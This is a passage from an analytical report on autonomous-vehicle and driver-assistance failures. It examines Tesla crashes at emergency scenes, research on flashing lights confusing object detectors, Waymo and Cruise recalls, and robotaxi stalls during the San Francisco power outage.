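The published data do not show whether Teslas are more likely to hit parked fire engines than parked vans. If they are, something about emergency scenes must be impairing the driver-assistance system. If the risk is the same, the system has a general weakness with obstacles in the road, and the emergency vehicle crashes only drew attention to it.

The 16 emergency and maintenance crashes fall in roughly the same years as the 143 frontal crashes in the agency's detailed review. If all 16 are among the 143, they make up 11%. Suppose that emergency vehicles account for a share $c$ of the crashes and a share $s$ of the obstacles that Teslas met. Their risk relative to other obstacles is then

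$$\frac{c/(1-c)}{s/(1-s)}$$

With $c$ at 11%, emergency vehicles would be about 2.4 times as risky as other obstacles if they made up 5% of the obstacles encountered, but only half as risky if they made up 20%. Nobody has published this share, $s$. It could be quite high on fast highways, where all 16 crashes took place, because a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane has often crashed or broken down, and a police car or maintenance truck soon stops behind it.

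The 11% figure is also uncertain. The frontal crashes include people, debris and moving vehicles, so emergency vehicles must be a larger share of the stationary vehicles that Teslas hit. But a crash into a police car is hard to leave unreported, and the agency searched specifically for crashes like this, which could inflate the figure. The inquiry began with emergency vehicles because of how its staff selected cases, so its initial focus is weak evidence that emergency vehicles were over-represented.

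Some of the other crashes suggest a general weakness. The vehicle in Laguna Beach had no lights on, and in July 2023 a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. Flashing lights could still have added to the problem at night, and researchers can test this without Tesla's records.

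### What flashing lights do to object detectors

Feldman, Shams and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu did so in 2024 with five dashboard cameras bought online. They studied object detectors, programs that find objects in an image and give each one a confidence score between 0 and 1. A driving system ignores anything that scores below a chosen threshold.

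Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, extended the tests to seven driver-assistance cameras, including the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They filmed a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, with the lights off and then on, and ran four widely used detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors scored the car above 0.9 in the Tesla footage. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated and fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors. One detector scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

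The researchers also checked that the flashing was responsible. A light sensor aimed at one set of lights showed a peak at about 1.3 flashes per second, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate. In a test with a phone camera five metres from the car, confidence stayed high in daylight even with the lights on, but the lowest score from one detector, Faster R-CNN, fell from 0.95 in bright light to 0.59 in the dark. This fits the Tesla crashes, most of which happened at night.

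The size of the effect depended on the lights. Across 14 flashing patterns, blue lights had little effect on Faster R-CNN, which still scored the car above 0.9 in 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. But a driver approaching one of the Tesla scenes had it in view for eight seconds on average, long enough for about ten flashes, so a detector that lost a fire engine for part of each flash would have many other chances to find it. Flicker alone therefore doesn't explain why a car would fail to react for the whole approach.

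It could do more damage if later stages depend on steady detections, as Uber's path prediction did in Tempe. Feldman and colleagues tried three tracking programs, which link detections from one frame to the next, but none made up for the lost detections. Whether Tesla's software had a similar weakness is unknown.

Their proposed fix, which they named Caracetamol, runs two detectors side by side. One receives the original image, so that the system loses nothing it would have found before. The other receives an image from which a filter has removed the glare, and the researchers had retrained it on night-time scenes with artificial emergency lights. A last step combines the results. They tested it on real footage of emergency vehicles from YouTube:

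| Detector | Average confidence before | After retraining only | After retraining and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from training on more examples, which the researchers had to make themselves because a large public set of driving images contained no night-time scenes with emergency lights on. This is a simple case of distribution shift, in which the detector fails to recognize the vehicle and no competing aim is involved. Retraining alone barely helped one of the other two detectors and made the other worse, so extra data won't necessarily fix the problem. The scores also measure only confidence, not how often the improved system would report a vehicle that isn't there, which is what drivers complained about in the inquiry into unexpected braking.

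The link to Tesla's crashes is unproven. When asked whether the effect had caused them, Feldman and colleagues answered, "We do not know." They used Tesla's camera but not its detection software, and many of the Teslas also had radar. Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, a reprint of a WIRED article, also reports the agency's statement that some driver-assistance systems had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in their path, though the agency named no manufacturer. The experiments make a recognition failure more believable at night-time scenes, but they don't explain the daytime crashes or those involving vehicles without lights.

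### The fire engine that drove on the wrong side

A moving emergency vehicle poses a different problem. On the night of 17 August 2023, a fire engine on its way to a call hit a driverless car carrying one passenger at Turk and Polk streets in San Francisco. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023), the car had entered the intersection on a green light, and the fire engine had its lights and siren on. CBS News reported that the passenger bumped her head and that a firefighter at the scene said the car had not yielded. The Star (2023) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

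Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), published the next day, gives the company's account. Buildings hid the fire engine until it was close to the intersection. The car identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view. But the fire engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car recognised the risk of a collision and braked, but too late to avoid the crash.

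If this account is right, the car recognised the fire engine but failed to predict its movement. Software can usually assume safely that a vehicle will stop at a red light and keep to its own side of the road. A fire engine on a call may lawfully do neither, and police hand signals can also override the usual rules. Uber's software in Tempe relied too heavily on an object's label to forecast its path, but here the label was the most useful clue, because it was the reason to expect the vehicle to run the light.

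Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, or about 800 a day. The company did not say how many of these went badly, and city officials were complaining at the time that robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Although such encounters were common, the collision involved a rare combination of a blind corner, a red light and a fire engine in the wrong lane.

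Cruise's remedy suggests that poor prediction was only part of the problem. Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (October 2023) describes better forecasts of whether a fire truck will drive through a red light, and how fast. It also describes cars that slow to 70% of the speed limit at the first sign of a siren, before any emergency vehicle is in sight, and that look for earlier places to stop near intersections. Slowing down makes the car more cautious about a siren it can already detect, without requiring a better forecast. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a car that had been driving at the limit would need only about half the distance to brake. Cruise's driverless cars stopped operating later that month after a different crash, so there was little time to see whether any of these changes worked.

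A prediction failure is therefore the best-supported explanation, though nearly all of the support comes from Cruise. A priority failure remains possible because Cruise's account does not give the time when the car first detected the siren. The car may have detected it several seconds before reaching the intersection and driven on because its light was green, or the siren may have become audible only as the fire engine appeared, too late for the car to make that choice.

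## Unusual obstacles: a towed pickup, a utility pole, gates and chains

Four months after the fire engine hit Cruise's car, two Waymo robotaxis also misjudged the path of another vehicle, which was moving slowly just ahead of them. This led to the first of three recalls over unusual obstacles that Waymo reported to NHTSA between February 2024 and May 2025. Waymo owns all its vehicles, so it had updated them before filing each recall. The vehicle numbers below count every car that had the old software, including those that hit nothing.

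| Obstacle | Collisions | Fault that Waymo described | Vehicles | When the fix reached the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 2, on 11 December 2023 | Wrong forecast of the pickup's motion | 444 | 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| Utility pole | 1, on 21 May 2024 | Low damage score, and no hard road edge on the map | 672 | 29 May to 6 June 2024 |
| Gates, chains and similar barriers | 16, from December 2022 to December 2024 | How the software detected the barrier or responded to it | 1,212 | 7 November to 26 December 2024 |

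The recall form has a separate entry for the cause of a defect, and Waymo marked it "NR" (not reported) in all three recalls. Waymo's descriptions of the defects are therefore the best evidence about their causes.

### The towed pickup

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix towing a pickup backwards. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and touched the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

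The software had detected the pickup but predicted its motion wrongly. Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck, in a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A car's wheels roll forwards and backwards but hardly slide sideways, so the way a car points is normally a good guide to where it will go. If a pickup were moving at 30 mph and pointing 10 degrees away from the direction of the road, a forecast based on the way it pointed would show it drifting sideways at about 2.3 metres per second, enough to cross a lane in a second and a half. But the tow truck was pulling this pickup straight ahead. Alternatively, the software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would. Waymo has not published the forecast, but either error could have made the lane seem about to clear.

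The pickup kept its odd angle, so each new position should have been evidence against such a forecast. Uber's software in Tempe discarded the positions that showed Elaine Herzberg crossing the road, and Waymo's may have given too little weight to the pickup's observed movement. The second collision makes a momentary sensor glitch very unlikely as the cause. It also shows that every car in a fleet has the same flaw until the company updates the software.

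Waymo called such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. That is probably true of a pickup towed at that angle, but odd objects on tow hooks and trailers are more common. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists a video from 13 May 2024, four months after the fix, of a Waymo car in Phoenix that repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree. In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked how the system accounts for moving objects that normally stay still. Nobody has published the cause of the tree incident, which may have been a different fault. Still, the incident suggests that the fix dealt with badly aligned vehicles but left a wider difficulty with towed objects.

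### The pole that the software had detected

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving to pick up a passenger when it pulled over in a Phoenix alley and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. According to The Robot Report, poles lined both sides of the alley at road level rather than on a curb, and yellow stripes marked the way through.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

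1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system "assigned a low damage score" to the pole.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The car had detected something where the pole stood, because software can't score an object it hasn't detected. Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do.

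Planning software needs some estimate of this kind because a car has to be able to touch certain things. Leaves, plastic bags and overhanging twigs all appear in its path. If the software treated every one of them as a wall, the car would brake for litter and often get stuck, which is a version of the false-alarm problem that worried Uber. One common solution is to give each possible path a cost:

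$$C = T + pD$$

Here $T$ scores the path's delay, discomfort and inconvenience, $p$ is the probability that the car hits the object, and $D$ is the object's damage score. The software generates several paths and picks the one with the lowest $C$. Waymo has not published its own formula, and the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Possible path | $T$ | $p$ | $C$ if $D=2$ | $C$ if $D=1{,}000$ |
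|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in along the edge of the alley, through the pole | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1,001 |
| Stop in the middle of the alley | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Drive on and look for another place | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The car stops in the middle of the alley when the damage score is 1,000. If only that score is changed, to 2, the car drives into the pole even though a collision is certain, because a small bump is then penalized less than an awkward stop.

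The same formula suggests why the map mattered. If crossing a hard road edge carries a very high penalty of its own, the car will stay away from the pole whatever the pole's damage score. Waymo added hard edges near poles to its map and updated how its software responds to poles. The Robot Report says the software update corrected the low damage score.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous systems, includes a guess that the car could have driven down the centre of the alley without trouble. That would fit the formula, since $D$ has no effect on a path where $p$ is zero. The post also raises the question of how the low score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The error may have gone unnoticed partly because it was harmless unless the other three conditions were met. Most utility poles stand behind a curb, where a car has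 no reason to go. Simulation could also have missed the error if the simulator gave the planner objects with correct scores already assigned, because the fault lay in how perception produced the score.

Three of the four questions have fairly clear answers here. The car could have avoided the pole, since at 8 mph it needed only a couple of metres to stop. It drove into the pole instead, but otherwise carried out an ordinary pullover. It is harder to say whether it recognised the situation. If the software mistook the pole for something soft, such as a cardboard tube, the low score was reasonable for that object and the failure was in recognition. If it correctly identified the pole and still gave it a low score, the error was in the value it assigned.

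Even in that second case, the collision would not quite be a priority failure, because the software estimated that the damage would be slight and so did not rank a tidy pullover above serious damage. If the software gave too little weight to damage in general, the fleet would also regularly hit parked cars and walls. The fault seems to have been confined to the damage estimate for one kind of object.

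The collision still fits the safety-specific hypothesis better than the crashes in Tempe or at emergency scenes do. The driving skill was intact, and the error was in the score that was supposed to keep the car from hitting things. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warned about bias in the part of a system that scores outcomes, and this is a small example. Better steering and forecasts would not have prevented the collision. But knowing that a wooden pole is hard is also part of understanding the scene, so a defender of the competence-gap hypothesis could fairly claim this case too.

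### Gates and chains

The pole collision happened eight days after NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 22 initial incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The agency told Waymo that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates or chains, seven that NHTSA had cited and nine more that Waymo supplied. None injured anyone. Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement and was working on updates when NHTSA's investigation began. It reports that the final update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the one for the utility pole, according to The Star's *US closes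 probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 involving crashes and one involving an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

Thin barriers such as chains are hard for a lidar to detect because it scans in rows. If the rows are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at a distance of 30 metres, so a chain one centimetre thick can hang between two of them for much of its length. The few points that land on it may look like noise. The posts at either end are easier to detect, but the gap between them can look like an entrance.

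It is also hard to judge how bad hitting a gate or chain would be. Most thin things that hang in front of a car are harmless, and even a chain or a plastic barrier arm may only scratch the paint. If $D$ represents physical damage alone, a low score for a light barrier arm could be accurate, but it would leave out the fact that the barrier means the way is closed. NHTSA's second letter makes this point by treating gates and chains used to control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, like signs and signals. A map can't fully solve the problem, because a gate that was open when the mapping car passed may be shut the next day. A robotaxi that avoided all gates couldn't collect passengers from many apartment blocks.

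Waymo attributes the defect to failures in detecting obstacles or responding to them, without giving the share of each. Individual crash reports suggest that both occurred. In May 2024, a Waymo car turned into a university parking lot in Tempe and hit a chain across the entrance. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which reproduces Waymo's filing, doesn't mention a stop, so the car may not have detected the chain. In December 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed gate arm, which then rose to let another vehicle through. The Waymo car tried to go through too, and the arm came down on it, according to a second filing on the site. The software had evidently detected the gate but failed to predict that it would close again.

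The most puzzling collision came in July 2025, months after the whole fleet had received the fix. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) describes a car that stopped for a closed barrier arm at a Los Angeles parking lot, then moved forward and hit it at 2 mph. Because the car had stopped, an initial failure to detect the arm can't explain the collision. The filing gives no reason, but the car may have lost track of the arm at close range, predicted that it would rise, or put too little weight on avoiding it.

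### Tesla's Robotaxi and the bollards

A passenger filmed a Tesla doing something similar in Austin in August 2026. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ rams through bollards weeks after ‘impeccable’ claim* (2026) describes a Model Y, with nobody in the driver's seat, turning into a triangular area closed off from traffic by flexible plastic posts. The car stopped, crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and waited, then pushed through the posts and drove on. Potter, in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards*, describes the same stopping and creeping but says the car inched ahead instead of backing out. The posts had been there since at least February 2024, and the collision injured nobody.

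Commentators disagree about the cause. The Driven's *Not quite impeccable* (2026) interprets the video as showing that the car failed to recognise the bollards. Electrek argues that the car must have detected them, since it stopped for them several times, and that it mistook the area for a right-turn lane and then failed to find a way out. Both could be partly right if the car missed the posts when it began the turn and detected them once it was close. Electrek's inference about the later moments is stronger, but a video from the passenger seat can't show what the software had classified or how much weight it gave to avoiding the posts. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA appears to have published a cause.

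A human may also have been driving. Tesla's remote operators can go beyond assisting a car and control it directly. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that an operator hit a tree stump in May while trying to get a car out of a dead-end road, and that this was the third such crash Tesla had reported. If an operator pushed through the posts in Austin, or approved it, the collision is weak evidence about the software's priorities.

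If the software was in control, this is the best candidate so far for a priority failure, because the car had apparently detected the posts and could have stayed where it was. One possible mechanism is a penalty for standing still that grows the longer the car is stuck. In the terms of the earlier illustration, if hitting the posts carries a penalty of 5 and the penalty for waiting rises by 0.2 each second, pushing through has the lower penalty after 25 seconds. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) acknowledges a related gap between detection and response on faster roads, where the company's cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

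The video doesn't show whether the car can tell plastic from concrete, though Electrek also warns that it can't and could do the same to concrete bollards. The software may have correctly judged that the posts would bend, in which case it was right about the damage but ignored the closure. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) notes that NHTSA had recently closed an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software hitting bollards, chains and gates in parking lots, so the Austin car was not the first to have trouble with them.

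### Which faults better sensing would have cured

Sharper sensors would probably not have prevented the collisions with the pickup, because both cars had already detected it. They needed a forecast that relied more on how the pickup was moving than on which way it pointed. A wrong forecast makes $p$ too low, and the car then takes a path that looks clear. A larger penalty for hitting a pickup would have helped only if the software still assigned some probability to contact.

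Avoiding the pole required a higher damage score. In the illustration, a damage score of 2 keeps the total for the path through the pole at 3 or less, whatever the value of $p$, so the car would choose that path even if it knew exactly where the pole stood. But if the score was low because the car mistook the pole for something soft, better recognition would have corrected the score as well.

Better sensing would probably have prevented some of the collisions with gates and chains, perhaps including the one with the chain in Tempe, but Waymo has not published enough to show how many. Better sensing would have been less likely to prevent the collision in which a car stopped at a closed barrier arm and then drove into it, unless the car had lost track of the arm.

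In Austin, the Tesla might not have turned in at all if it had recognized the posts earlier. Once it had stopped in front of them, better sensing would have helped little. If the software was driving, it needed a higher penalty for crossing a closed boundary. A more accurate damage score would not have provided that penalty, because plastic posts bend and hitting them does little damage.

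## Cruise's dragged pedestrian and the San Francisco power cut: two failures of fallback

The Tesla in Austin, or whoever was controlling it, drove on when it could have stayed where it was. When normal driving breaks down, a driverless car's fallback rules usually have to determine whether it moves or stays still. Two failures in San Francisco came from rules that erred in opposite directions. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath it. In December 2025 Waymo's robotaxis stopped at traffic lights that had lost power to wait for a remote worker's confirmation, and stalled cars held up an ambulance and fire crews.

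### How the robotaxi came to hit her

The fullest account of the 2023 crash is a report by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published it, with redactions, alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and was much more critical of the car's design.

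At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the robotaxi, which had no passengers, and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

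| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi's software commands braking and a swerve to the right | 19.1 mph |
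| 0 | Robotaxi hits her, and its front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | Robotaxi starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | Robotaxi stops again, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. They show that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but the software sent its first braking command half a second later than that. If the robotaxi had begun braking one second after the Nissan struck her, it would have had about 15 metres to stop. That requires a deceleration of only about 2 m/s², which is gentler than the braking that would have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

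The software correctly identified both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it forecast for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path, so it failed to predict that the Nissan might hit her. After the Nissan's impact, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road.

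Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before anyone was hurt. While the pedestrian was walking through its lane, it sped up by 8 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be clear by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that drivers must slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. This is the part of the crash that comes closest to a priority failure, since the software had recognised a pedestrian and accelerated anyway. However, it would presumably have done the same at any crosswalk where its prediction was similarly certain. The fault would then be a weak rule for ordinary driving rather than a good rule that failed in a rare situation.

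Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. The agency reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and found five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person.

### Why it pulled over

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how the software chose what to do after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, which side of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. Such a routine is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term overstates the safety of the result, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

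On this occasion the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Two errors sent it forward:

- **The side of the impact.** The software worked out where the collision had happened from its most recent tracking of the object. The pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view. The software recorded a side collision, for which the prescribed response was to stop in the outermost lane.
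- **The edge of the lane.** The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map had a wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable place to stop.

Exponent names the first error as the root cause and the second as a contributing factor. By its account, correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still, because a frontal collision called for an emergency stop and a correct map would have shown that the car had nowhere further to go.

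Cruise's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. In choosing its response to a collision, it treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as if it were a person. The car therefore pulled over on the assumption that it might have hit someone. Unlike in Tempe, identifying her as a pedestrian would not have helped.

The pullover was a safety measure, intended to get a damaged or stationary car out of traffic. The software carried it out as designed but with incorrect information about the scene, so the dragging was mainly a recognition failure. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. No record suggests that it identified a person under the car and still gave priority to clearing the lane.

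Her body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The car stopped because the mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered a response meant for mechanical faults, not because it had found her. Koopman, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

A wrong estimate does not explain everything, though, because somebody had designed a rule that let the car move on the strength of that estimate. Suppose that $q$ is the probability that a person is trapped, $H$ is the harm from moving in that case, and $B$ is the benefit of clearing the lane. Moving makes sense only if

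$$qH < B$$

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should stay where it is unless the chance that someone is trapped is below one in 10,000. The car could hardly be that sure no one was trapped when an object had just disappeared from view at its front bumper. Cruise has not said publicly whether its software estimated this probability or acted only on the side of impact it judged most likely.

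Waiting a few seconds for a human would have reduced the uncertainty, but the car paused for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the pullover was already under way, and they could see and hear what had happened. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move. He suggests that Cruise may have designed it to clear the road quickly because people had heavily criticised the company for robotaxis that stalled and blocked traffic. If this conjecture about motive is right, Cruise's engineers had put too much weight on $B$ in advance, much as Uber's had put too much weight on avoiding false alarms.

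### What the recall changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites as grounds that the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had tried to show regulators a full video, sometimes over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging. It did not find that they had intended to mislead.

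The November recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise updated the collision detection software and reported that, with the new version, the car would have stayed where it first stopped. The recall did not address the earlier prediction failure, in which the software had not accounted for a possible collision between two other road users. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting service. By January 2025, according to NHTSA, the company had stopped operating and none of its software was running on public roads, so the update never had a real test in driverless service.

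Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a fuller version of the same filing, estimates that the old software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. If the estimate is right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 40%. One crash can't show whether the company was somewhat unlucky or its estimate was too optimistic. At the estimated rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have such a collision every ten weeks to two years on average.

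### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car would first request confirmation from remote assistance that it could proceed, and wait for the answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It attributes the trouble to a backlog caused by a spike in confirmation requests. Waymo (2026) adds a timeline in its answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid robotaxi rides. The company had detected some dark signals by noon without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and responses slowed.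 Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and required outside help by the regulator's definition. But in more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. Its summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

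Waymo warns that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one for every four the fleet crossed. The cars could evidently recognise a dark signal and respond appropriately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the breakdown looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

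### How the queue grew

The confirmation rule was sensible on an ordinary day. A signal that looks dark may have lost power, or the car may have failed to see a lit lamp. If the lamp is red and the car treats the intersection as a four-way stop, it could pull out in front of traffic with a green light. Waymo has not explained the rule this way, but invented numbers can show how the value of a check depends on the circumstances.

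Suppose that one traffic signal in 1,000 has no power on a normal day, and that a car fails to detect a lit lamp at one signal in 10,000. About one in 11 of the signals that look dark to the car is then working, so it is worth checking with a human. In a blackout that has cut power to 90% of the signals in an area, only about one in 90,000 dark-looking signals is working, so checking with a human is almost pointless, but the cars still do it.

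They also all ask at once. A company can employ far fewer remote assistants than it has cars because the cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons. The power cut made hundreds of cars need help for the same reason within a few hours. For example, 20 assistants who can each answer two requests a minute can handle 40 between them. If the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a car that joins the queue will wait 15 minutes, although the team is only a fifth too small. The real queue would grow more slowly as it lengthened, because a waiting car presumably sends no new requests, but each waiting car may be standing at an intersection.

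Stalled cars can also block cars that have already received an answer from remote assistance. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in pictures of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats every car as a separate case. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, the first cars they help could still be blocked by others.

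Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises another possible cause. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo's filing describes slow answers but does not mention lost connections. Either problem would leave a car waiting, and no published data distinguish between them.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce how often its cars request remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there treat dark signals as dead without checking each one. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told city supervisors that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also set up an internal alert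 for spikes in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can step in sooner. The SFCTA adds that the company gave its emergency hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems.

Waymo had a remedy in place within about six weeks, which suggests that the cars already had the skill to cross and that an old rule was stopping them. Its lawyer made a similar point to the regulator in January, according to the CPUC's *Reporter's Transcript* (2026). Waymo had set up the confirmation rule early in its deployment and deliberately biased it towards asking. The rule had worked in smaller outages, and the company kept it as the fleet grew.

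The update relaxes a safety check, but that doesn't necessarily make the cars less careful. Information about the blackout gives a car much better evidence that a dark signal has no power, so it can cross with the same confidence as before and without a human's help. This evidence is weakest at the edge of the marked region, where a signal that looks dark may still be working. Waymo has not published how its cars have performed at dark signals since the change.

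The remedy also addresses only one reason hundreds of cars might request help at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell supervisors how many cars it has per remote worker, how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the supervisors doubted whether the promised changes were enough. Four months later, Waymo's cars caused what KQED (2026) calls a "traffic meltdown" during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic. If remote assistance was again the bottleneck, which isn't established, the blackout update would not have helped.

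### Why one rule held and the other did harm

During the power cut, Waymo's cars kept to their rule of waiting when they were unsure, but the ride service broke down. Neither Waymo's account nor the city's findings mention a collision at a dark signal. In the terms of the constrained-optimisation test, reward fell while the listed costs apparently did not rise, which is the reverse of what the safety-specific hypothesis predicts.

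That is weak evidence about safety in general. The failure was mostly in the support that the cars relied on, since many of the stalled cars could probably have crossed safely. Their caution still worked in an unfamiliar situation, partly because it was simple. A car only needs to detect that it is unsure in order to stop and ask for help. Cruise's pullover depended on a correct picture of where the person was, where the lane ended and what lay under the car, so it was vulnerable to the kind of error that an unusual collision produces.

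Each company might have benefited from part of the other's rule. If Cruise's car had waited for an answer in October 2023, staff who had seen the collision could have told it to stay put, and a few seconds' delay would barely have affected other traffic. If more of Waymo's cars had pulled to the side before asking for help, fewer would have blocked the road. Remote assistance has weaknesses besides delay, including mistakes by staff, and one wrong answer played a part in Waymo's trouble with school buses.

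### When a stopped car is the hazard

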